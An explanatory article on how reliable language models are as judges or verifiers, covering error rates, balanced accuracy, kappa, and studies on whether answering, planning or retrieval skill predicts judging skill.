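# How reliable language models are as judges, and how to test a model separately for each role

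## Roles in a language-model system and how a judge's errors are counted

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The simplest product built around one sends it a question and shows the user the reply. Larger systems make several model calls for each request and give each call its own job, such as planning the work, looking things up, producing the result or checking it. Each job is a role, defined by the instructions the model gets, the material it may see and the actions it may take.

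A judge is a model that grades outputs, compares them, or accepts or rejects them. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists graders, critics, verifiers and examiners among the names in use. Developers like judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and fixed programs handle free text badly. A single overall score can almost entirely miss the errors that determine whether a judge deserves trust.

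### One system, five roles

A company might want a system that answers employees' questions from its internal documents. Someone asks how much parental leave a part-time employee in the Lyon office gets. The planner breaks the question into steps: find the general leave policy, the supplement for France and the rule for part-time contracts, then combine them. The retriever searches the company's files for each step and ranks the passages. The executor reads the passages, does the arithmetic and writes the answer. A verifier then checks the answer and releases it or sends it back. The verifier is a judge inside the system, so a wrong answer that it passes goes straight to the employee.

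Another judge is outside the system and scores a batch of finished answers. The company uses the total score to decide whether a new version is better than the old one, or whether to launch at all.

| Role | Instruction | May see | May do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Break the question into steps | The question, a list of document collections | Write a plan |
| Retriever | Find passages for each step | The plan, the search index | Search and rank |
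| Executor | Carry out the plan | The plan, the passages | Call tools, write the answer |
| Verifier | Decide whether the answer holds up | The question, the answer, the passages | Release or return the answer |
| Outside judge | Score the finished system | Questions, final answers, perhaps model solutions | Record a score |

One model can fill every row. Gu and colleagues write the act of judging as

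$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is the context (mostly the prompt), $\oplus$ joins the two, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting score or verdict. Put an instruction to write a plan into $C$ and the same $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is a planner. Software reflects this: in Inspect, the evaluation framework of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), "grader" is a named slot, and the user binds any model to it, or several models that grade independently. It also follows that an error rate belongs to a model together with its context. A figure for one prompt and one view of the evidence need not hold for the same model under another.

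Permissions matter as much as instructions. In many benchmarks, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, point out, the roles exist only in the prompts, and nothing stops the model that should certify a piece of work from rewriting it instead. Their own benchmark puts each role in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own access rights. The planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit or run anything. The executor edits and runs code but gets only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements and a read-only record of what the executor did, and issues the verdict. If the roles need different capabilities, Kim and colleagues reason, the best model for one of them need not be the best for another, so they treat the assignment of models to roles as something to vary in an experiment. (Their verifiers, when they gave a verdict at all, passed about half of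 the work that failed.)

A judge can also do some of the work of other roles. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that plan their own evaluation, run searches or code to check claims, and keep notes between steps. A verifier of this sort would search the company's files itself for the French supplement. Its judging would then include some planning and retrieval, and a failure in either could make the verdict wrong. This is one reason to expect skills to carry over partly between roles.

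### Forms of judging

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls judging point-wise when the judge sees one output, pair-wise when it sees two and list-wise when it sees more, and sorts the results into scores, rankings and selections. Point-wise verdicts range from a plain yes or no to a mark out of 5, 10 or 100. The verifier in the company's system has to work point-wise, since it receives a single answer and must decide whether to release it. The outside judge can either mark each answer alone or compare the old version's answer with the new version's and pick the better one.

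Comparing answers is in some ways easier than scoring them, and Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models agree with people more closely when they compare. But a judge that must pick a winner will pick one even if both answers give the wrong number of weeks, unless the prompt allows a "both bad" tie. Comparing every pair among ten versions of a system also takes 45 comparisons per question, while scoring them takes ten scores. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy that many still use: ask twice with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. They also noted that scores may shift more than relative preferences when the judge model is replaced.

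A judge can work with or without a reference answer, which is a solution already known to be correct. On ten maths questions, each shown in both orders, the 2023 version of GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the direction of the effect is unsurprising. The company's personnel department can write reference answers to a hundred test questions for the outside judge to use. The verifier has no reference answer for a live question, because the system is there to answer questions that don't already have one. Testing a judge with references therefore doesn't measure how well the verifier works.

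The verifier does have the retrieved passages. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term "groundedness check" for checking whether the retrieved sources support each claim. It lists coverage (whether the answer includes the key facts) and source quality as separate checks. An answer can be fully supported by a passage and still fail on source quality, for example if the passage comes from a leave policy that expired two years ago.

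Some checks need no language model. A deterministic grader is a program that applies fixed rules and always returns the same result for the same input. It might, for instance, compare the number of weeks in an answer with the number on file. Anthropic describes such graders as fast, cheap and objective, but says they can fail a valid answer that comes in an unexpected form; model graders can handle free text, but their results vary from run to run and they need calibration against human graders. Where a deterministic grader is suitable, it can also supply the true labels needed to count a judge's mistakes.

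### The same verdict and the right verdict

A judge is consistent if it returns the same verdict when shown the same answer again. Papers also call this self-consistency or test-retest reliability. A judge is correct if it returns the right verdict, and it can be highly consistent but seldom correct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme example of a judge that always prefers the answer in position A, which would be perfectly consistent but would not be judging quality at all. The paper also reports milder cases in real models. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, but their shares of wins for position A differed from an unbiased judge's 50% by about 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

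A judge can also repeat its marks almost perfectly and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models give each of 300 responses a mark out of 100, three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average mark from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none, and they marked 23 and 10 points too high on average. The people agreed closely with one another, so noise in their marks explains little of this. Both models are now old, and all the responses came from a very weak generator (GPT-2 with 124 million parameters), so the correlations can't be taken as figures for current judges.

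*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a pre-registered audit of 12 judges on 2,377 student essays, found that one or two calls already gave a reproducible score, but averaging repeated calls did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained human on most of the essay sets. Averaging does not remove a judge's consistent leniency. On the Portuguese essays, the judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, although their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant offset does not change a correlation, but if the company uses a pass mark to turn marks into verdicts, the offset affects which answers pass.

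Tests that edit an output and look only for a stable verdict can also mislead, because a judge may keep its verdict even when the edit matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. The verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and it must change when a minimal edit alters that quality. For example, the verdict should stay the same if the answer about Lyon is reworded, but change if 16 weeks becomes 26. Among judges with a stability of at least 0.90 on harmless edits, the paper reports a stability of 0.945 but a responsiveness of only 0.319 to edits that altered the relevant quality.

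### Counting the errors

Suppose the company has 100 answers from its system, and people who know the policies have established that 90 are good and 10 are bad. The verifier checks all 100.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Bad outputs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The verdict matches the truth in 88 + 5 = 93 cases, so the judge is "93% accurate". The two kinds of mistake look very different when each is divided by its own row:

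$$\text{false-accept rate} = \frac{\text{bad outputs accepted}}{\text{all bad outputs}} = \frac{5}{10} = 50\%$$

$$\text{false-reject rate} = \frac{\text{good outputs rejected}}{\text{all good outputs}} = \frac{2}{90} \approx 2.2\%$$

The verifier lets through half of the wrong answers. It is still useful, because it reduces the share of wrong answers among those employees receive from 10% to 5.4% (5 in 93). But its 93% agreement is unimpressive, because a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would reach 90% on this set.

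Balanced accuracy averages the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and the share of bad outputs that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{88}{90} + \frac{5}{10}\right) \approx 0.74$$

This equals 1 minus the average of the two error rates. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.5, the same as a coin.

Cohen's kappa takes another route to the same worry. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of accepting:

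$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.93. The correct label is "good" 90% of the time and the judge accepts 93% of the time, so the chance agreement is $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.93 + 0.10 \times 0.07 = 0.844$. Kappa is then $0.086 / 0.156$, about 0.55. By the convention that *AdversaBench* (2026) cites, values above 0.8 count as strong agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, so this judge falls below moderate. Such drops are common. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) highlights a medical case with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, and Norman and colleagues found kappa below raw agreement for all 21 of their judges.

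Kappa has its own defect. When one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance rises towards the observed agreement, and kappa falls even if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge in the example keeps its two error rates but grades 1,000 answers, of which 10 are bad, it accepts 968 of the 990 good answers and 5 of the bad ones. Raw agreement rises to 97.3% and balanced accuracy stays at 0.74, but kappa falls to about 0.26.

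Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, take this dependence on the mix of good and bad as a reason to choose judges by balanced accuracy. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 labelled responses are safety violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Plain accuracy is higher for B (0.90 against 0.85), but balanced accuracy is higher for A (0.81 against 0.75). Whether A is the better judge depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, and balanced accuracy gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. A company that fears wrong leave advice more than a delayed answer may want other weights, which is a good reason to report both rates along with any summary.

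Their argument is strongest for the outside judge, whose job is to tell versions of a system apart. If a share $g$ of a system's answers is good, the judge will accept a share of

$$(1 - \text{false-reject rate}) \times g + \text{false-accept rate} \times (1 - g)$$

With the error rates above, a version with 90% good answers scores 93.0% and one with 80% scores 88.2%, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 4.8. The true difference is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, here 0.48. Ranking judges by this factor gives the same order as ranking them by balanced accuracy.

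Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures agreement between raters, and that someone who knows the truth has no chance agreement to correct for. This is fair where the truth is known, but the "truth" is often a label from a person who might have decided otherwise. A judge's kappa can then be compared with the kappa between two people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) looks for models whose kappa is within one standard deviation of the average among its human raters, which was 0.801.

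Early work validated judges by how often they agreed with human preferences. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons between chatbot replies, about as often as people agreed with each other. This agreement rate measures how well a judge picks the reply people prefer, but it cannot be used to calculate the judge's false-accept rate.

The company already knows which of its models plans well, which finds the right passages and which writes the most accurate answers, but this is only limited evidence about which to use as the verifier. Noticing that an answer has left out the French supplement surely takes some of the same knowledge as finding the supplement. But a judge starts from a finished, plausible answer and often sees different material. It can also fail by accepting answers it should reject, a mistake that a score for planning or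 answering does not count.

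## Whether skill at answering predicts skill at judging

Developers often choose a judge by its results on answering benchmarks or its leaderboard rank, as Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Before You Judge*. The company with the leave policies would then choose as its verifier whichever model answers the most leave questions correctly. One team found that the best writers in a set of models were also the best judges. Another found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and correctly judging someone else's answer to it. These findings can both be right because the teams measured different things.

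### Checking and producing

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. A judge also needs to find only one mistake to reject an answer. A verifier that notices the missing French supplement can send the answer back without working out the right number of weeks. Accepting an answer is harder, because to pass "16 weeks" the verifier has to establish that no rule is missing. That takes most of the work of answering, and there is no quick check like the multiplication. Earlier findings are mixed. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) cites one study in which verifying was easier than generating on certain tasks and another in which models generated better than they evaluated.

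People usually understand more language than they can produce. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested whether the same holds for language models, using 14 models and three tasks, two of them in German. In the first task, a question rests on a false assumption, like a question about the age of the present king of France. The speaker has to challenge the assumption, and the judge has to say whether a given reply challenged it. The second task is a choice between words such as "the" and "a" where the context calls for one of them (we say "the sun", not "a sun"). The speaker picks the word, while the judge says whether a finished sentence is appropriate. In the third, the speaker fills in a colour so that a conclusion follows from some statements, and the judge says whether a given conclusion follows. A selection of the results:

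| Task | Model | Accuracy as judge | Accuracy as speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions (one of two datasets) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Word choice | Qwen-3-14B | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Word choice | Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Word choice | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Word choice | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Deduction | LLaMA-8B | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Deduction | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Deduction | GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

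Many of the models, especially the smaller ones, did better at judging than at answering. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a wrong word, but they judged word choice less accurately than Mistral-7B, a far weaker model that chose wrongly 40% of the time. The deduction scores overstate how well the models judge, because random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50 on true-or-false questions. LLaMA-8B's 0.51 is therefore no evidence that it could check deductions. Formatting also makes the comparison less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.05 as a judge of deductions, but the researchers' program could read only 5% of its replies.

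The word-choice task does suggest one way checking can be easier. Most of the models had a strong habit of writing "a", so they often failed as speakers when the context required "the". Yet they marked the sentence with "a" as inappropriate when they saw it, so they apparently had the knowledge but didn't use it when writing.

A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem may also fail to see where a solution goes wrong. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave eight open models two worked solutions to a maths problem and asked whether both, one (and which) or neither was correct. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, judged 90% of pairs correctly on grade-school problems but only 61% on competition problems. The four strongest judges recognised over 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct, but had the most trouble when both were wrong.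 This fits poorly with the idea that a judge needs to find only one mistake, since each wrong solution contains at least one. Presumably most of these pairs came from hard problems that the judges would have struggled to solve too.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found the same weakness outside mathematics. They built a benchmark of business and finance questions and collected human labels for 1,200 model responses. Judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but their verdicts came much closer to the human labels when they had reference answers written by people.

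A newer study, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), covers 4,530 answers by six systems to 755 questions about perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells. Some of the questions concern medians and extremes across the published literature. About 20% of the answers were correct. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers, and its kappa against the true labels was 0.557. Giving it eight retrieved passages made little difference (33.2% and 0.576). This is unsurprising because eight passages are too few to establish the median of a whole literature. A judge that lacks the knowledge to assess an answer can therefore reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

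### Comparing whole models

A developer choosing a judge from several models wants to know whether the models that answer better also judge better. This could be true even if every model judged worse than it answered.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 15 models, treating GPT-4o's choice of the better reply as correct. They ranked the models as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their replies to those of an older GPT-4. They ranked them as judges by having each model choose the better reply in such pairs and measuring its agreement with GPT-4o by Cohen's kappa. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.839 on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark with many open-ended requests, and 0.971 on the 500 more technical instructions of Arena-Hard. On a third benchmark,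 WildBench, it was about 0.94.

These correlations exclude pairs on which GPT-4o, the arbiter, changed its choice when the order of the two replies was swapped. Liu and colleagues discarded those pairs from the judging test, which removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval items and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard items. Without this filter, the correlations were 0.743 and 0.793. Discarding pairs on which the arbiter is guessing makes the measurement cleaner, but a judge in actual use can't skip close cases, so the unfiltered figures may be nearer to what a developer would see. The correlations also depend on the choice of arbiter. With Llama 3 70B in place of GPT-4o, the Arena-Hard correlation was still about 0.9, but with small models it was much lower.

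Any test of this design is also likely to show some correlation, because GPT-4o's preferences define both good writing and good judging. A model with similar tastes will tend to write replies that GPT-4o prefers and to pick the same replies as GPT-4o when judging. But whether a part-time employee in Lyon gets 16 weeks is a question of fact, and a model with excellent taste in replies could still approve an answer with the wrong number.

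The trend also appears when the test is about correctness. Lin and colleagues had 11 models answer questions and then judge answers by three other models as correct or incorrect. On MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects) and GSM8K (the grade-school maths problems), the models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. The trend was weaker on several sets of chat questions. So if the candidates range from poor to excellent, answering skill is a fair guide to judging skill on both kinds of test.

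### Comparing single questions

Lin and colleagues also looked inside each model: does it judge better on the very questions that it can answer? At first sight the effect is enormous. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had a judging score of 88.8 on questions that it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest. (The score is F1, which combines the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers it recognised.)

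Much of this gap probably has nothing to do with the judge's knowledge. Questions that defeat the judge tend to defeat other models too, so the answers to them are more often wrong, and the judges were bad at wrong answers. On the three datasets that the authors discuss most, every judge called more answers correct than really were, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. To remove this influence, the authors recorded three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the judge model answered it correctly ($G$), whether its verdict on the other model's answer was right ($J$), and whether that other answer was correct ($A$). They then computed the partial correlation

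$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

where each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. The result measures how closely $G$ and $J$ go together after subtracting what $A$ predicts about each of them. With 11 judges and three datasets there were 33 values. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. On MMLU Pro they ran from 0.13 to 0.29.

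A model can answer a question correctly and still misjudge another model's answer to it. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% as judges on MMLU Pro questions that they had answered correctly and the other model had answered incorrectly. A knowledgeable judge should find these cases the easiest, and they also determine the false-accept rate.

These low values need careful interpretation for two reasons. First, some of the weakness is unavoidable, because a judge that gets the question wrong can still assess an answer correctly. If the correct option is A and the judge believes it is C, it will still be right to reject F. Second, on the chat datasets, the "answer" was itself a verdict on which of two replies was better, so "judging" meant reviewing another model's verdict. The MMLU Pro and GSM8K figures are closer to what the company wants to know, but the models made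 so few mistakes on GSM8K that there was little variation to correlate.

The link also varies by task. Sieker and Zarrieß found that GPT-4o completed 92% of the deductions it had judged correctly, compared with 14% of those it had misjudged. In the word-choice task, GPT-4o did better on the items it had misjudged, choosing the right word in all of them, compared with 64% of the items it had judged correctly.

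Skill at answering can predict skill at judging strongly across models but only weakly across questions. In a hypothetical example, a weak model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and gives correct verdicts on 60, while a strong model answers 90 correctly and gives correct verdicts on 85. The model that answers better also judges better. But if the strong model's 15 wrong verdicts are spread randomly across the questions, only one or two will fall on the ten it can't answer, and the other 13 or so will fall on questions it can. Its ability to answer a question would then be no reason to trust its verdict on that question.

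In maths experiments by Stephan and colleagues, judges ranked models well even though their individual verdicts were unreliable. Large judges consistently chose the better model's solutions more often, and small judges did so for over 90% of model pairs. Yet when the weaker model was right and the stronger one was wrong, the judges often decided correctly less than 20% of the time. They favoured the stronger model's solutions, perhaps because of how it wrote. Simple statistics about word choice and grammar predicted 70–75% of their verdicts. Such a bias helps an outside judge rank two versions of a system, but not a verifier, which has to judge each answer correctly.

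### Letting the judge answer first

Stephan and colleagues also compared two ways of using a third model. It could choose between two solutions, or it could write its own solution and take part in a majority vote. On average the vote did at least as well. A judge's own answer can therefore be worth more than its opinion of other answers, and Lin and colleagues propose a procedure, self-reference, that puts this answer to use:

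1. The judge model receives only the question, reasons step by step and commits to an answer.
2. A program copies this answer into the judging prompt as the "reference answer", next to the answer under review.
3. The judge solves the question again and compares its result with both answers.
4. It explains its decision briefly and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The study's ordinary judging prompt already told the judge to solve the question independently. Self-reference adds an answer that the model wrote before it saw any other answer.

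In the authors' example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie. The judge's own answer is 17. The answer under review is 11, so the judge should reject it. Now suppose that the judge had made a mistake and added the 12 apples before halving, which gives 11. If it trusts its reference, the outcomes are:

| Judge's own answer | Answer under review | Verdict | Result |
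|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 17 (right) | Accept | Correct |
| 17 (right) | 11 (wrong) | Reject | Correct |
| 11 (wrong) | 17 (right) | Reject | False reject |
| 11 (wrong) | 11 (wrong) | Accept | False accept |
| 11 (wrong) | 22 (wrong) | Reject | Correct by luck |

If a judge relied entirely on its own answer, its false-reject rate would be the share of good answers that are to questions it gets wrong. Its false-accept rate would be the share of bad answers that contain the same mistake as its own, which is more likely if the two models are related. Real judges solve the question a second time and may detect the mistake, but Lin and colleagues name this spread of errors from answers to judgments as a limitation of the method.

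Self-reference raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, the value rose from 0.28 to 0.57. Part of this rise is nearly automatic, because when the verdict depends on the judge's own answer, the two are more often right or wrong together, whether the judge is good or bad. The more useful result is that self-reference beat ordinary judging on MMLU Pro only for models that answered more than about 50% of the questions correctly. The authors expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

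Under this procedure, the company's verifier would work out the Lyon entitlement before it receives the executor's answer. This takes an extra call per question and makes answering accuracy a better guide to which model should judge. The procedure suits questions with a definite answer, but it's unclear what the reference should be when several quite different answers would be good. Lin and colleagues tested it only on verdicts about single answers.

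### Choosing among close candidates

The 15 models that Liu and colleagues ranked range from Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to models with 72 billion parameters. Almost any test of ability will rank the largest of these above the smallest. The company is more likely to be choosing among three strong models, and a high correlation across all 15 is only weak evidence that skill at answering predicts skill at judging among those three.

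An invented example makes this concrete. Twenty models take an answering test and a judging test. From fourth place down, every model has the same rank in both. The top three are:

| Invented model | Questions answered correctly | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Rank as answerer | Rank as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 35% | 9% | 0.78 | 1 | 3 |
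| B | 90% | 28% | 8% | 0.82 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 89% | 18% | 8% | 0.87 | 3 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks. Here $d$ is 2 for A, 2 for C and 0 for everyone else, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{20 \times 399} \approx 0.994$$

The correlation is almost perfect, even though the top three models on the answering test rank in reverse order as judges. A company that chose a judge by the answering test would pick A, which accepts nearly twice as many bad answers as C. Reversing the order of the top six would still leave a correlation of 0.95.

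Liu and colleagues' scores for a larger set of 23 models show a similar pattern. Across all 23, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings of the models' writing and the models' agreement with GPT-4o when judging works out at about 0.89, but among the 12 best writers it is about 0.36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second as a writer and tenth as a judge, while Llama 3.3 70B was twelfth as a writer and fifth as a judge. Twelve is a small sample, and noise will account for some of these differences in rank. But the 12 models' judging scores ran from 62.0 to 80.8, so picking the wrong one could mean using a much worse judge.

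In the maths study, Qwen 2.5 72B was the best of the eight models at solving the problems, but it came third as a judge on all three datasets, each time behind Qwen 2.5 14B, which is about a fifth of its size. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the particular rankings are of little use today. The problem of range remains, because developers still choose among the models with the highest scores. They can easily rule out weak candidates by their answering scores, but they then have to test the remaining few as judges, on answers already known to be good or bad.

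## Whether a good planner or retriever makes a good judge

A model needs some idea of the right answer to answer a question or judge someone else's answer, but it can plan or retrieve without one. Planning and retrieval scores should therefore predict judging ability less well than answering scores do. The few relevant studies suggest the same, though none was designed to settle the question.

### What each role demands

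A planner succeeds if it proposes one course that works. There may be ten ways to find the leave entitlement of a part-time employee in Lyon, but the planner needs only one and doesn't have to identify why an eleventh would fail. A retriever has to put the relevant passages near the top of its list, which it can often do by matching topic and wording, without working out what the passages imply. A judge receives a finished output that may contain any kind of fault or none. It has to detect any errors or omissions and reject a faulty output, however fluent it is.

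These demands overlap, since noticing that something is missing takes some of the knowledge needed to plan for it or look it up. But some faults take other skills to notice.

Suppose the company's French policy gives 16 weeks of leave and adds: "Part-time employees take the same number of weeks. Pay during leave is in proportion to contracted hours." An employee on a half-time contract asks how many weeks she gets. The retriever puts exactly this passage first. The executor then misreads it and writes that leave is in proportion to contracted hours, so she gets 8 weeks, and it cites the passage. The model that did the retrieving now acts as verifier:

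| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited passage cover part-time leave in France? | Yes |
| Does the answer use the wording of the passage? | Yes |
| Is the arithmetic right? | Yes, half of 16 is 8 |
| Do the weeks shrink with the hours under this rule? | No, only the pay does |

Only the last check exposes the error, so a verifier that stops after the first three accepts the answer. Skill at retrieval helps with the first two checks.

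The usual retrieval scores can't register this kind of failure. A common one is

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages among the first } k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

If the French passage is the only relevant one, recall@5 is 1 here, whatever the executor writes or the verifier decides. Another common score, NDCG, also reflects how high the relevant documents are ranked. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) criticises such scores because they don't measure whether the retrieved text helps a model produce a good answer.

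Retrieval scores can be poor predictors even of how well a system does at the next step, answering. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Recall@5 alone explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Adding whether the correct answer appeared in the text that reached the answering model raised this to 25.7%. An answer can be lost after retrieval because the system often has to cut the retrieved text to fit a length limit. This removed the answer for 27% of the questions for which the retriever had found every needed paragraph. Recall does not measure this loss, because it happens after the retriever has done its work.

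### Planners as judges of plans

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) compares 14 models as planners for analysing customer-service calls. Each plan is a list of steps, and each step has a tool, an instruction and the numbers of the earlier steps it depends on. The main tools are a database query and a search of call transcripts. One example query is to compare staff quality scores on unresolved calls in which the customer's mood turned from negative to positive. The database doesn't track changes of mood within a call, so a plan that relies on it for them won't work.

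Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the plans, including its own, in two ways. It compared each plan's steps with those of a reference plan that people had checked, which gave one of seven ratings from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". It also scored seven separate qualities, such as format and choice of tool, which a formula combined into a mark out of 100. There were 500 test queries. These are some of the results with the simpler of two planning prompts:

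| Planner | Plans rated very good or better | Rank of 14 | Mark out of 100 | Rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 49.75% | 1 | 74.06 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 41.12% | 2 | 82.82 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.95% | 5 | 77.98 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.80% | joint 7 | 83.33 | 1 |

It is unclear which model plans best, because the same judge ranked o3-mini first by one method and next to last by the other. Some marks also measure things that matter little for judging, such as format. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest for matching tools to instructions but lost almost half of its marks for format.

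Nathan and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, by comparing its ratings of 80 plans with ratings by people, and did the same for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average F1 of 0.92 across the seven ratings, and GPT-5 had 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4, a middling planner, was therefore slightly the better judge. The margin was very thin, since Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the people on 73 plans and GPT-5 agreed with them on 72. Most of the gap in F1 comes from the "very bad" rating, which the people gave to only seven plans.

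The order may even reverse for a verifier that passes every plan it rates "good" or better. Human raters placed 51 of the 80 plans below "good". The published counts for each rating imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would have passed four or five of these, and GPT-5 between one and three. These numbers are too small to justify preferring GPT-5, but they show that "slightly stronger" means little until one has decided which errors matter.

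Both judges were given the reference plan, which the planners did not have. Nathan and colleagues also measured how much this helped Claude Sonnet 4. They took the three best versions of each plan from its revision history and checked how often the judge ordered them as people did. Agreement on whether a plan used both main tools where both were needed was 94% with the reference plan and 60% without it. Agreement on whether the dependencies between steps were right was 97% with the reference and 96% without it. The judge could apparently check dependencies from the plan alone, but often needed the reference to notice that something was missing.

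The study therefore gives one example of a middling planner that judged well when it had a reference. It can't show whether better planners tend to be better judges, because GPT-5 was not among the 14 planners, which leaves only one model with a score in both roles.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, used four models in both roles, on household tasks such as making a sandwich. The procedure had these steps:

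1. The judge reads a goal and a list of actions that a person took in a simulated home.
2. It marks unnecessary actions for removal and names any that are missing.
3. The planner revises the list accordingly.
4. The two repeat this until the judge has no more objections, for at most five rounds.

The researchers labelled the errors by hand. Recall here is the share of the errors that the judge flagged, so 100% minus recall is the share it missed. Precision is the share of its objections that were justified, and the F-score combines the two. Each judge worked with each planner, which gives 16 pairings:

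| Model | Recall as judge | Precision as judge | Average F-score as judge | Average F-score of the judges it worked with as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 84–89% | 96–99% | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| o4-mini | 85–90% | 80–91% | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 75–81% | 89–93% | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62–68% | 98–100% | 78.7 | 85.5 |

When DeepSeek-R1 objected to an action, it was almost always right, but it missed about a third of the errors. It would suit a system in which every objection takes up a person's time, but not one that treats a lack of objections as approval. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% of the errors in a single pass and never exceeded that in further rounds, while Gemini 2.5 rose from 74% to between 84% and 89%.

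Changing the judge moved the average F-score by 13 points, while changing the planner moved it by less than one. DeepSeek-R1 did as well as any other model as a planner but was the weakest judge. However, the planners only had to apply corrections to lists that people had produced, which is much easier than planning from scratch. The last column is therefore a poor measure of planning skill, and the study doesn't include a better one.

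Three of the four judges had their best F-score when the same model was also the planner, while the fourth, LLaMA 4 Scout, had its worst. Hariharan and colleagues suggest that each model has internally consistent standards. But the three leads over the next-best planner were only 1.1 to 2.0 points, and the researchers report no repeated runs, so the differences could be noise. The pattern is also weak evidence about how models judge their own plans, because the original actions came from people.

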